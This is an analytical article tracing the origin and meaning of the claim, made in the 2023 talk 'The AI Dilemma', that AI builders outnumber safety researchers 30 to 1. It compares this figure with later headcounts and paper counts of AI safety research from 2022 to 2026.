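# The claim that AI builders outnumber AI safety researchers 30 to 1

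## What Harris and Raskin said in March 2023

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk on the risks of artificial intelligence, "The AI Dilemma", in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. Near the end, Harris said that the people building AI outnumber the people working on its safety by 30 to 1. He did not say where the number came from. The ratio compares numbers of people, not money, computing power or published papers.

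The claim relies on a common division of AI research into capabilities research and safety research. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, such as write better code or recognise speech more accurately, while safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defined safety research as any project whose main aim is to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than improve their capabilities. Its examples included making models easier for humans to interpret, proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended, policy research, and research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects).

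A definition based on aim leaves much to judgement. A technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions more faithfully probably makes it both safer and more useful, so the engineer who develops it could count as either a builder or a safety researcher.

### The speakers and their audience

Harris had been a design ethicist at Google, as Lester Holt of NBC told viewers in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, an interview from the same spring. He and Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that studies how technology companies' incentives shape their products and users. In 2023 they were best known for *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. Steve Wozniak of Apple, who introduced them on stage, said the film had reached 100 million people. Neither speaker opposed AI itself. Raskin had worked since 2017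 on a project that uses AI to translate animal communication, and he told the audience early on that he loved and believed in much of the technology.

The talk grew out of phone calls Harris received in January 2023. In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalled that friends inside the AI labs had called to warn him that a large jump in capabilities was coming and that the race between the companies was out of control. He first asked whether a thousand people hadn't already been working on AI safety and governance for a decade. On stage two months later, he argued against nearly the same reassurance.

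Harris and Raskin turned the insiders' worries into slides. They showed these to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the podcast page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The YouTube page, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), describes the 9 March session as a private gathering of "leading technologists and decision-makers". OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later. The Center released a podcast version of the talk on 24 March and the video on 5 April. In May, Harris and Raskin gave the talk again at Summit at Sea, and the recording is titled *Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin discuss The AI Dilemma*.

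On a later page, *The AI Dilemma*, the Center for Humane Technology reports 3.6 million views for the video. The Center also says the talk informed briefings to state governors and encouraged safety teams inside technology companies to push harder. The view count suggests that the 30-to-1 figure, presented to a room of industry insiders, reached many people who had no easy way to check it.

### Where the claim comes in the talk

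In the talk, Harris and Raskin mainly argued that companies were racing to release large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to the public before anyone knew whether the models were safe. They asked for a slower public release, and said explicitly that they were not asking anyone to stop the research.

About three quarters of the way through, Harris raised several reassuring thoughts and rejected each one. The first was that companies were at least releasing the technology slowly. He said ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had taken four and a half years. He also rejected the idea that nobody would put the technology in front of children. Snapchat had added a chatbot a week earlier, and Raskin showed it responding cheerfully when he posed as a 13-year-old being groomed by an adult.

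The next reassurance they considered was that there were at least "lots and lots and lots of safety researchers". The only answer was the 30-to-1 ratio. Harris started to add another fact, broke off, and moved on to the reassurance that the people doing the research were at least academics with no profit motive. He said they were not, because only huge companies could now afford the computing clusters, and academia's share of results had collapsed. The last reassurance was that the smartest people in AI safety believed there was a safe way to proceed. Harris countered it with a survey in which many AI researchers gave a sizeable chance of human extinction. A viewer's list of chapters puts the start of the passage on safety researchers at about 49:30 and the start of the last exchange at 50:23, so the passages on safety researchers and academia together took less than a minute.

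Harris had raised a point about how many people work on safety, but he answered it with a ratio, which does not quite address it. If a thousand people worked on safety, as he had supposed in January, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean 30,000 people building AI. A listener could accept that ratio and still fairly call a thousand "lots". The ratio can show that a thousand is small compared with the number of people building AI, and that seems to be how Harris meant it.

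### The wording

In The Singju Post's transcript of Harris and Raskin's talk, Harris describes "a 30 to one gap in people building and doing gain of function research" and contrasts these people with those "who work on safety". A second transcript, Harris and Raskin's *The Ai Dilemma*, has the same wording except that it writes "1" as a numeral. Its editor tidied other parts of the talk and cut the broken-off remark that followed, so the agreement on this sentence is some reassurance that anything unclear in it comes from what Harris said, not from the transcription.

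A "gap" usually means a difference, which between 9,000 people and 300 people is 8,700. But "30 to one" only makes sense as a ratio, 9,000 divided by 300, and listeners probably understood it that way.

The term "gain of function" comes from virology, where it refers to altering a microbe to give it a new ability. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution gives the example of bird flu, which had an estimated fatality rate of 60% but did not spread between humans. In 2012 two research groups published results showing that five mutations could make the virus spread between mammals. Applied to AI, "gain-of-function research" roughly means capabilities research, but the term also suggests a laboratory accident.

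The comparison to gain-of-function research is loaded and imprecise. Much capabilities research, such as work on speech recognition, produces nothing obviously comparable to a more contagious flu. Virologists who do gain-of-function work also often defend it as a kind of safety research that prepares for natural outbreaks, whereas Harris contrasts it with safety work.

The phrase "people building" is harder to interpret. Harris may have meant a single group who both build AI systems and extend what they can do, or two groups, builders and researchers, added together. An engineer who adds an existing model to a shopping website does not count on the first reading but probably does on the second.

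Nor did Harris say where these people work. At least three populations would fit his words:

- researchers at the companies that train the largest models, which suits a talk about a race between a handful of firms;
- everyone who publishes at the main machine-learning conferences, in universities as well as companies;
- all engineers who work on AI products of any sort.

He introduced the figure with the phrase "in the field", which could refer to any of them. The third group is bound to be far larger than the first, so the ratio could be 30 to 1 for both only if the count of safety workers also changed.

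That count depends just as much on who is included. On a narrow reading, "people who work on safety" are specialists in catastrophic or existential risk from AI, and in 2022 there were only a few hundred of them. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* combined three estimates of their number. One of the three had an average of 267 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in technical safety research and 81 in governance and strategy. The 90% range for the technical group alone was 110 to 552.

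If "AI safety" is defined broadly, the number of researchers could run to many thousands. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* noted that the term had recently come to cover problems such as bias as well as existential risk, which annoyed some people in the field and pleased others. Georgetown University researchers used the wider meaning when they counted safety papers. AI Impacts had also used a fairly wide definition, as its examples included policy work on how to maximise the public benefits of AI.

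The talk supports both a broad and a narrow definition of who works on AI safety. Harris and Raskin told the audience that they had not come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse", the scenario in which an AI improves itself beyond human control. Most of their examples were of more immediate dangers, such as voice-cloning scams, automated hacking, blackmail and chatbots that befriend children. If those are the dangers, the people who work on safety should include fraud specialists, security engineers and the staff who test chatbots before release. But the reassurances around the ratio concern "the smartest people in AI safety" and the chance of extinction, which sounds much more like the few hundred specialists.

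Because the claim is a ratio, the number of people on one side determines the number on the other. About 350 safety specialists would imply some 10,500 builders, which might be a plausible number of active researchers. A hypothetical 5,000 people working on safety in the broad sense would imply 150,000 builders, and "people building" would have to include many people who aren't researchers. Whether Harris's sentence is true depends on which people were counted, so it cannot be checked until someone specifies them.

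### Sources and reactions

The Center for Humane Technology published some twenty citations under the YouTube recording of the talk, but none for the 30-to-1 ratio. The citations roughly follow the order of the talk and include one for ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users, then one for Snapchat's chatbot, then one for academia's falling share of large AI results. The ratio comes up in the talk between the last two.

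The omission could be an oversight, or the speakers may have picked up the figure in one of their many conversations with researchers. High standards for inclusion probably don't explain it, since two of the neighbouring citations are Twitter posts. Nor was the list limited to sources the Center had on the day of the talk, since the Snapchat link leads to a *Washington Post* article published five days later, on 14 March. The most likely written origin is a "30x" on a slide in the State of AI Report 2022, an annual slide deck by the investor Nathan Benaich, written that year with Ian Hogarth.

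The talk's best-known statistic did have a citation but drew far more criticism. Harris said that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of human extinction "from our inability to control AI", and the Center linked this to the 2022 survey by AI Impacts. The survey's 738 respondents were 17% of the conference authors contacted, and 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, accused Harris and others of spreading a falsehood and pointed readers to a fact-check by the professor Melanie Mitchell. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, later defended their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing among other things that the median estimate of extinction risk in the 2023 edition was the same among respondents who had given the subject little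 thought.

There seems to have been no comparable dispute over the 30-to-1 ratio in 2023. Published criticism of it from that year is hard to find, though a thorough search of news archives might turn some up. Repetitions of the ratio are nearly as hard to find, even from the Center, which describes safety researchers on its podcast page as "in short supply" but gives no number. In the NBC interview, Raskin brought up the extinction survey, but neither he nor Harris mentioned the ratio. Harris made a much stronger claim when Holt asked who was building the guardrails, answering that no one was.

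Harris used the figure on at least one other occasion, in a conversation whose transcript is undated. He described a "30-to-1 balance" between people racing to increase AI's power and people working on the risks, and said that society should flip it. This version defines the larger group more clearly, as people trying to make AI more powerful rather than everyone "building" it. But in the same sentence he moved from people to money, calling for "30 times investment into safety", as though the two were interchangeable. In later interviews he has preferred a spending figure of 2,000 to 1, which Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

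## How the figure was probably calculated in 2022

The 30-to-1 ratio probably came from a slide on which the number of authors at one machine-learning conference was divided by about 300, the number of people working on existential risk from AI. The figure of 300 came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and is much less reliable than the author count.

### The estimate of 300 people

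In a 2022 article for 80,000 Hours, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Benjamin Hilton estimated that around 300 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. About two thirds of them seemed to be doing technical research, and the rest worked on strategy and policy research or on advocacy.

Hilton described his method in a footnote to *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. He started from AI Watch, a database of organisations in the field and the people who work for them. For each organisation, he estimated the proportion of listed employees who worked directly on reducing existential risk. If an organisation had 40 listed employees and a quarter of them worked on relevant projects, it would add ten people to the total.

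These proportions were judgement calls, since Hilton had to decide, for example, whether a research agenda was specifically about safety. His total could also be too low if AI Watch lacked data on some organisations, or too high if it counted people twice or included people who had left the field. His 90% confidence interval ran from around 100 people to around 1,500.

Hilton also counted narrowly. One reader, who had talked to many people focused on AI, found the figure of 300 people surprisingly low. Another asked how it could still be so small after effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) had treated AI risk as a priority for most of a decade. Hilton replied that he was being "quite strict". He had excluded people still training for AI safety careers and everyone working on AI ethics or less extreme dangers. He had also excluded himself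 and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours, although he had just written a long guide to the problem. He was unsure whether to count the operations staff of safety organisations, but he thought such doubts mattered much less than the errors in the data.

Hilton spent three or four hours on the original estimate of 300. On 19 December 2022, after about two days of further work, 80,000 Hours replaced it with an estimate of 400 people and a narrower interval of 200 to 1,000. Hilton combined three estimates by taking their geometric mean (for three numbers, the cube root of their product), which gives an unusually high estimate less weight than an ordinary average would. A new count using AI Watch gave averages of 196 full-time equivalents in technical research and 151 in governance and strategy. The highest of the three estimates included an allowance for relevant work in universities and came to 580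 and 100 respectively. Hilton said the change from 300 to 400 reflected what he hoped was a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. The estimate of 300 had therefore been replaced by the time Harris gave his talk the following March.

One commenter objected to the idea of counting people who work "directly" on existential risk, because many other researchers do work that is technically indistinguishable from theirs. This seems right, and it means that more time with the database could not have produced a single correct number.

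### Slide 98

In October 2022, the old estimate reached a much larger audience through *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), which gave AI safety its own section for the first time. Slide 98, titled "AI safety is attracting more talent… yet remains extremely neglected", gave an estimate of 300 full-time AI safety researchers, with far more in the broader field. A chart beside the text, "Researchers by venue/field", had the label "30x".

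They cited the 80,000 Hours guide for the 300. Hilton's estimate of 300 people included some advocates, so calling them all "researchers" was already a slight change.

For the other side of the ratio, Benaich and Hogarth counted authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three large annual machine-learning conferences. Each conference has a web page listing its posters, the usual format for presenting an accepted paper. A five-line script, included with the slide's sources, collected the author names under each poster, combined them into one list and removed the duplicates, so an author with five papers counted once. Two people with the same name also counted once, and somebody who spelled their name in two ways counted twice. These errors are probably small compared with the uncertainty in the 300.

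The sources for the slide list two counts for each conference, one for 2021 and one for 2022. Dividing them by 300 gives these ratios:

| Conference | Authors, 2021 | Ratio to 300 | Authors, 2022 | Ratio to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 7,497 | 25.0 | 8,872 | 29.6 |
| ICML | 3,864 | 12.9 | 4,332 | 14.4 |
| ICLR | 3,112 | 10.4 | 4,115 | 13.7 |
| All three added | 14,473 | at most 48.2 | 17,319 | at most 57.7 |

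Benaich and Hogarth did not show the calculation behind "30x", but NeurIPS 2022 is the only single conference that fits, since 8,872 / 300 = 29.6. The 2022 ICML and ICLR lists together have 8,447 names and give a similar ratio of 28, but there is no obvious reason to leave out NeurIPS, the largest conference. The combined totals for all three conferences are upper limits because many researchers publish at more than one and are counted each time.

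If Benaich and Hogarth had chosen ICML or ICLR instead of NeurIPS, the label would have been "14x". Nothing about the three conferences makes NeurIPS the right one for measuring the size of the field. Its larger size is a reason to prefer it if the aim is to miss as few people as possible, but a merged list from all three would have served that aim better.

The choice of safety estimate changes the ratio even more. With the NeurIPS 2022 list, the ratio is 6 to 1 at the top of Hilton's interval (1,500 people working on existential risk) and 89 to 1 at the bottom (100 people). The revised figure of 400 gives 22 to 1. Counting only the technical researchers, about 200 of the original 300, gives 44 to 1, which is arguably the fairer comparison because few policy advocates write papers for NeurIPS. A label of "6x to 89x" would have represented the data more accurately.

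### Slips in the report

On the slide, Benaich and Hogarth described safety researchers as "orders of magnitude" fewer than those in the broader field. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the plural should mean a gap of at least a hundredfold, well above 30. They may have meant the entire field, which is certainly larger than the author list of one conference. In that case their description could be right, but the "30x" beside it measures something else.

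They also wrote that the broader field was growing faster than ever. NeurIPS had 18% more authors in 2022 than in 2021, and ICLR had 32% more. That is fast growth, but showing that it has sped up takes at least three years of data, and the slide's sources list only two.

Benaich and Hogarth made a third slip in the launch announcement, where they said the 300 safety researchers worked "at large AI labs". Hilton had estimated the number of people worldwide, wherever they worked, and gave no separate figure for large labs. The announcement then compared the 300 with "under 100" in the previous year's edition, which suggests that the number of safety researchers at large labs had at least tripled in a year.

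The previous edition, *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021), does not support that comparison. Hogarth and Benaich wrote in the executive summary that fewer than 50 researchers worked full-time on AI safety at the major AI labs. They reported on a later slide that fewer than 100 worked on AI alignment, the part of safety research that tries to give powerful AI systems goals in line with humanity's. The second count came from their own research into seven leading organisations, some of them academic, and excluded safety work on nearer-term problems.

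The "under 100" that they recalled in 2022 was a real figure, but it covered university groups as well as companies. The figure for major labs was under 50. Neither is comparable with the figure of 300 people worldwide, and much of the apparent growth could have come from counting people in more places. The safety field may well have grown quickly between 2021 and 2022, but these numbers aren't enough to tell by how much.

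### The link to the talk

Neither Harris nor the Center for Humane Technology cited a source for the ratio, but it probably came, directly or secondhand, from slide 98 of the State of AI Report. The report came out on 11 October 2022, five months before the talk, and included a chart on the same subject with the same number.

Most of the obvious alternative calculations give ratios quite different from 30, as the table shows, although 30 is a round number and somebody could have reached it another way. Anyone who looked up the 80,000 Hours figure in early 2023 and repeated the division with the NeurIPS list would have got 22. A ratio of 30 fits better with a calculation from before the revision of December 2022, such as the one on the slide.

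Harris's claim straight after the ratio, that academia's share of AI results had collapsed, also resembles the report. On slide 82, Benaich and Hogarth wrote that academics had run about 60% of large-scale AI experiments a decade earlier and now ran almost none. Two slides later, they headed a chart "Large-Scale AI Results". The Center for Humane Technology described its source for Harris's claim in very similar words, as "Percent of large-scale AI results coming from academia".

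However, the source it linked to was a tweet by John Nay, a researcher on AI and law. The tweet's identification number dates it to 26 January 2023, so Nay could have taken the point from the State of AI Report or found it elsewhere. Benaich and Hogarth had taken the data on slide 82 from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which had been online since February 2022. So although two neighbouring claims in the talk resemble two slides in the report, both may have come from elsewhere.

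The main reason to doubt that someone at the Center copied the ratio from the report is the missing citation, since linking to the report would have been easy. Perhaps it is more likely that Harris and Raskin heard the number on one of their dozens of phone calls with people in AI safety, many of whom would have known the report or the estimate behind it. That would explain both the match and the lack of a link. If the slide shown at about 49:30 in the video contains a copy of the "30x" chart, that would settle the question.

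### What changed between the slide and the talk

If slide 98 was the source, both sides of the ratio were described more broadly on stage. Authors at one conference were called "people building" AI and doing gain-of-function research, and an estimate that covered only existential risk was presented as the number of "people who work on safety".

Benaich and Hogarth had partly made the first change themselves. On slide 98 they compared safety researchers with the broader field, but in their executive summary they wrote that safety research was far behind "capabilities research". Someone who read both could easily conclude that the 8,872 NeurIPS authors were all doing capabilities research. But those authors included theorists who prove results about algorithms without building any product, and students who may have written one paper and left the field. They also included safety researchers,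 who should not be on that side of the ratio, though removing all 300 of them would only lower it from 29.6 to 28.6.

The engineers who never publish are a bigger problem. A company needs builders to run its computing clusters, prepare its data and turn its models into products, and most of them will never appear on a conference's author list. Meanwhile, academics counted towards the 8,872 even though Benaich and Hogarth say on slide 82 that academia had almost no part in large-scale AI projects by 2022. The talk was about a race between a handful of companies, so leaving out their unpublished engineers makes the NeurIPS count too low, and including the many academics outside that race makes it too high. There is no good reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

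Benaich and Hogarth were at least consistent on the safety side. Near the start of the report, they defined AI safety as work on the catastrophic risks that future AI could pose to humanity, so Hilton's estimate suited their purpose. Harris didn't define the term for his audience. A broad reading of his words would include fraud specialists and security engineers, whom Hilton didn't count. Adding them would lower the ratio, possibly by a lot.

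The two sides of the ratio also use different units. The 300 is a count of full-time equivalents, whereas the NeurIPS figure is a headcount, in which a student who spent a month on one paper counts as much as a professor. For example, Ilya Sutskever, whom slide 98 mentions, was then OpenAI's chief scientist and had started spending half his time on safety research. He would count as half a person among the safety researchers, but as a whole person in the NeurIPS figure if he had a single paper there on any subject.

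The figure also treats learners unevenly. Benaich and Hogarth reported on the same slide that more than 750 people had taken an online course in AI safety, over twice the number they counted as working in the field. Hilton's rules excluded such people until they had started work, while any student with a poster at NeurIPS was counted. The two groups aren't equivalent, since the student with a poster has already done some research, but a count of everyone entering either field would have looked different.

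Finally, the ratio for the whole field can be far from the ratio at a single employer. In 2021, Hogarth and Benaich counted 42% of the staff at Anthropic, then a new company building large AI models, as working on alignment. Anthropic therefore had fewer than two other employees for each alignment researcher.

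## Other counts from 2022 to 2026 and the ratios they give

Several people and organisations tried to measure AI safety research between 2022 and 2026. Several of their counts cover only safety research, so they give no ratio. The rest give ratios from 11 to more than 300 people or papers outside safety for each one in it. Some of that range reflects growth in the safety field, but much of it comes from differences in who or what each count included.

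### Counts of safety researchers

Stephen McAleese has made two counts of the AI safety field, both by listing organisations and adding up the people at each who work on safety. In September 2022 he estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. The 80,000 Hours estimate of about 300 people included only about 200 in technical work, so McAleese's technical count was about 50% higher.

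Three years later, McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents. He found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results, then visited their websites and estimated their numbers himself. His technical list has 70 entries, ranging from the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, down to researchers working alone. The estimates total 629, or 604 without three organisations that had closed.

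The technical counts are fairly consistent. Doubling in three years means growth of 26% a year, close to the 21% that McAleese got by fitting a curve to his data from 2010 onwards. His 2022 model predicted 484 people for 2025, so the field grew somewhat faster than he expected.

The fivefold rise in non-technical work is harder to accept. McAleese's fitted growth rate for it, about 30% a year, would have raised the count from 100 people to only 220. Some of the difference is real, since the European AI Office opened only in 2024 and accounts for 50 people on the list. But the later list probably also uses broader criteria. It counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and a member of the centre's staff replied that perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to the risks from very powerful AI.

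Other readers thought the total was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said the center had 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 McAleese had listed, and that several Chinese groups were missing. His main objection, which McAleese agreed with, was that the total covered only people at AI safety organisations and so left out academics who work on safety under another name. For example, the total omits a researcher who splits the week between testing language models and developing new alignment methods.

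In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* similarly called McAleese's figure of 1,100 a possible undercount. It estimated that "a few thousand" people were working on major AI risks, though not all of them focused on AI systems that might seek power. 80,000 Hours repeated the estimate in May 2026 in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. This seems to be the most recent headcount of the whole field.

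The 2025 article doesn't explain how 80,000 Hours got from 1,100 to a few thousand, so the newer figure is best read as an informed guess. The article also measures growth from the original estimate of 300 instead of the revised 400, which makes the growth look a little steeper.

### Aschenbrenner's 300 to 1

On 29 March 2023, twenty days after Harris's talk, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a ratio ten times as large. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) compares 300 alignment researchers with "plausibly" 100,000 capabilities researchers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) That gives 333 to 1, which he rounded to about 300 to 1.

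Aschenbrenner took his figure of 300 from a recent estimate of full-time technical safety researchers, which fits McAleese's first count. He found the estimate plausible "if we're counting generously", a qualification he made because he thought much of the work was only vaguely related to the hard part of the problem. He considered the hard part to be scalable alignment, which means keeping control of systems too capable for people to supervise reliably.

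The 100,000 figure is much less well supported. The only evidence Aschenbrenner offered was that 30,000 people attended ICML in 2021. The State of AI Report's sources list 3,864 authors at the same conference, so there were nearly eight attendees for each author. Many of the rest may have been students or engineers keeping up with the field. Aschenbrenner didn't show how he got from 30,000 attendees to 100,000 researchers, and he counted everyone in machine learning as a capabilities researcher, much as Benaich and Hogarth had done with the NeurIPS authors.

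Still, Aschenbrenner's comparison group is closer to the broad reading of "people building" AI than one conference's author list is. Anyone who took Harris's claim to mean the whole AI workforce should have expected a ratio closer to Aschenbrenner's.

### Safety staff at the leading companies

Aschenbrenner also reported that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about 7 researchers in a company of about 400. That is about 56 other employees for each researcher on the team, but the count leaves out anyone else at OpenAI who worked on safety in a wider sense.

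For 2025, McAleese estimated that 40 people did technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. That is 85 of the 604 technical safety researchers on his list, so about six in seven worked elsewhere. He also estimated that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had 10 people working on governance. Anthropic isn't on his non-technical list, probably because the list is incomplete.

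All of these counts are outsiders' estimates. Safety headcounts published by the companies are hard to find, so journalists have relied on rough guesses. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) judged that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most.

The counts of AI builders are no more reliable. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on an anonymous website, refers to OpenAI's expansion to 8,000 employees. Dividing that by McAleese's 15 would give a ratio of more than 500 to 1, but the ratio would mostly reflect how many people OpenAI needs to run a large business. The 15 dates from the previous year and leaves out governance staff, while the 8,000 includes salespeople and product managers.

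### Counts of papers

Papers are easier to count than people because they are public and dated, but a count of papers measures output rather than the number of researchers. One researcher may publish ten papers in a year while another, inside a company, publishes none.

The oldest of these counts gives the second-largest ratio of all. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University had sorted the scientific literature into clusters of papers that cite one another. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya, who worked at the center, searched these clusters for phrases such as "adversarial example" and "reward learning". They then read samples from the most promising clusters and kept eight, which contained 15,197 papers in total. AI research came to over 1.9 million papers, so about 1 in 125 belonged to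 a safety cluster.

Their three areas were robustness (getting systems to work under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and reward learning (having a system infer what people want). Little of this work resembles what 80,000 Hours counted. The largest cluster contains 4,406 papers, nearly all about inputs altered to fool a model. Another 2,252 concern robots that learn from people or work alongside them.

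Toner and Acharya estimated what share of each cluster was relevant to safety, and applying those shares leaves roughly 12,500 papers, or about 1 in 150. They also warned that other relevant papers were probably scattered across the clusters they left out. One of these, with 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, came closest to the subject of Harris's talk. They described it in an appendix but didn't count it because most of it wasn't technical.

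The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the same centre, later used a machine-learning model to label individual articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported in April 2024 that about 30,000 safety articles were published between 2017 and 2022. They made up 2% of AI research, or one safety article for every 49 others. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, again about 2%. Safety articles more than quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research grew too.

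The newest data, from 2019 to 2024, suggest a higher share for safety. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. Its page for AI as a whole lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 1.84 million. Safety articles therefore make up about 3% of AI articles, a ratio of about 32 other articles to each one on safety. The same calculation gives 21 to 1 for the United States and 67 to 1 for China.

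The match between the 32 and Harris is a coincidence, so it doesn't support the claim. ETO uses what it calls a "very broad definition" of safety, and its first edition listed algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the themes. The ten companies with the most safety articles include the car-parts maker Robert Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Semafor noted OpenAI's low profile in the first edition and pointed out that not all safety research appears as papers.

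The apparent rise from 2% to 3% is also uncertain. ETO rounded the earlier shares, so 2% could mean anywhere from 39 to 66 other articles for each safety article. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new edition also builds on an expanded classification of research fields, and that change alone could have moved the numbers.

The clearest evidence of change comes from the three conferences that Benaich and Hogarth used. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019 by title and abstract. It put research on fairness and on the truthfulness of models into separate categories, so "safety" here is narrower than in ETO's data. In 2022, 48 of 4,998 papers were about safety, or one for every 103 others. In 2026, 999 of 11,979 were, or one for every 11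 others, although that count excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

The ratio of 103 for 2022 is more than three times the "30x" on the State of AI Report's slide from the same year, partly because the newer analysis included only safety work from the conferences. Much safety work comes out as blog posts, reports and workshop papers, so the conference figures understate it. Some of the steep rise since 2022 could also come from existing safety researchers submitting to conferences more often.

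But most of the growth seems to come from new people. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The other 804 papers suggest that many people now do safety research outside the kind of organisation McAleese listed, which gives some support to 80,000 Hours' guess of a few thousand people.

The same data raise a doubt about the company estimates. Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI staff appeared on 74 safety papers at these conferences and Anthropic staff on 51, yet McAleese's estimate of 15 safety researchers at OpenAI is less than half the estimate for Anthropic. Perhaps 15 is too low, or perhaps many of the OpenAI staff on those papers had left or spent most of their time on other work.

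### Why the ratios differ

The table lists the counts, with the slide's ratio first. For papers, the comparison group is all other AI papers, many of which are not capabilities research.

| Source | Date | Who or what counts as safety | Who or what counts as capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report 2022 | October 2022 | 300 people working on existential risk | 8,872 authors at NeurIPS 2022 | 30 to 1 |
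| McAleese, first count | September 2022 | 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents | | |
| Aschenbrenner | March 2023 | 300 technical researchers | 100,000 machine-learning researchers | 333 to 1 |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI only | March 2023 | 7 people on one team | 393 other employees | 56 to 1 |
| McAleese, second count | September 2025 | 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents | | |
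| 80,000 Hours | May 2026 | "A few thousand" people working on major AI risks | | |
| Toner and Acharya | February 2022 | 15,197 papers in three technical areas | 1.9 million other AI papers | 124 to 1 |
| ETO, 2017–2022 | April 2024 | 30,000 articles, very broad definition | All other AI articles | 49 to 1 |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | 2025 | 45,000 articles, same approach | All other AI articles | 49 to 1 |
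| ETO, 2019–2024 | 2026 | About 56,000 articles | About 1.8 million other AI articles | 32 to 1 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 2022 papers | 2026 | 48 conference papers | 4,950 other papers | 103 to 1 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 2026 papers | 2026 | 999 conference papers | 10,980 other papers | 11 to 1 |

If the number of safety researchers stays at 300, the ratio is 30 to 1 against the 8,872 NeurIPS authors, 100 to 1 against everyone who attended ICML in 2021, and 333 to 1 against Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000.

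Changing what counts as safety research can matter nearly as much. With the total fixed at the 2026 conference papers, the ratio is 11 to 1 if all 999 safety papers count and 79 to 1 if only the 150 linked to a known safety organisation or funder do. Changing the definition on either side moves the ratio by a factor of seven or more, which is close to the entire change at the conferences between 2022 and 2026. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about whether safety research is catching up by comparing ratios from two different sources.

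### Research that AI systems do

A headcount is a useful measure of research effort if each person does roughly the same amount of work. That assumption was always rough, and it is weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of the work at the leading companies. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Cowork, an Anthropic product for people who don't write code. Anthropic built it in under two weeks, and its coding system, Claude Code, wrote most of the program, so a count of the project's staff would miss most of the programming labour.

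In *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (November 2026), the newsletter writer Michael Parekh illustrated the gap between AI companies and their customers with a single 36-hour research run. The run used 31 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and cost about $1,250 at list prices. A company can start many such runs without hiring anyone.

The ratio would stay the same if AI multiplied everyone's work equally, but there is no particular reason to expect that. If 30 capabilities researchers each had an AI system that added the work of four more people, and one safety researcher had a system that added the work of one, the headcount would still be 30 to 1, but the ratio of work done would be 150 to 2, or 75 to 1. With the two multipliers swapped, it would be 60 to 5, or 12 to 1.

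Unequal access to the best models could push the ratio up. Parekh cites Axios reporting that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their most capable models for internal use. If the companies did so, everyone building AI there could use those models, but most of the safety researchers on McAleese's list work elsewhere and would have to use weaker ones unless the companies made exceptions.

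Safety work can also benefit from language models and computing power. The analysis of conference papers used a language model to read 55,794 abstracts. At two minutes each, that would have taken one person about 1,860 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, but a count of safety researchers would not include it. A company could also double its safety research by giving the same team more computing power, or halve it by taking some away, without changing its safety headcount.

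## The ratio as an argument that safety is neglected

Benaich and Hogarth put "30x" on their 2022 slide beside the statement that AI safety was "extremely neglected". In everyday English, a neglected problem is one that gets less attention than it deserves. People who compare charitable causes also use the word in a narrower sense, which depends only on how many people or dollars are already devoted to a problem.

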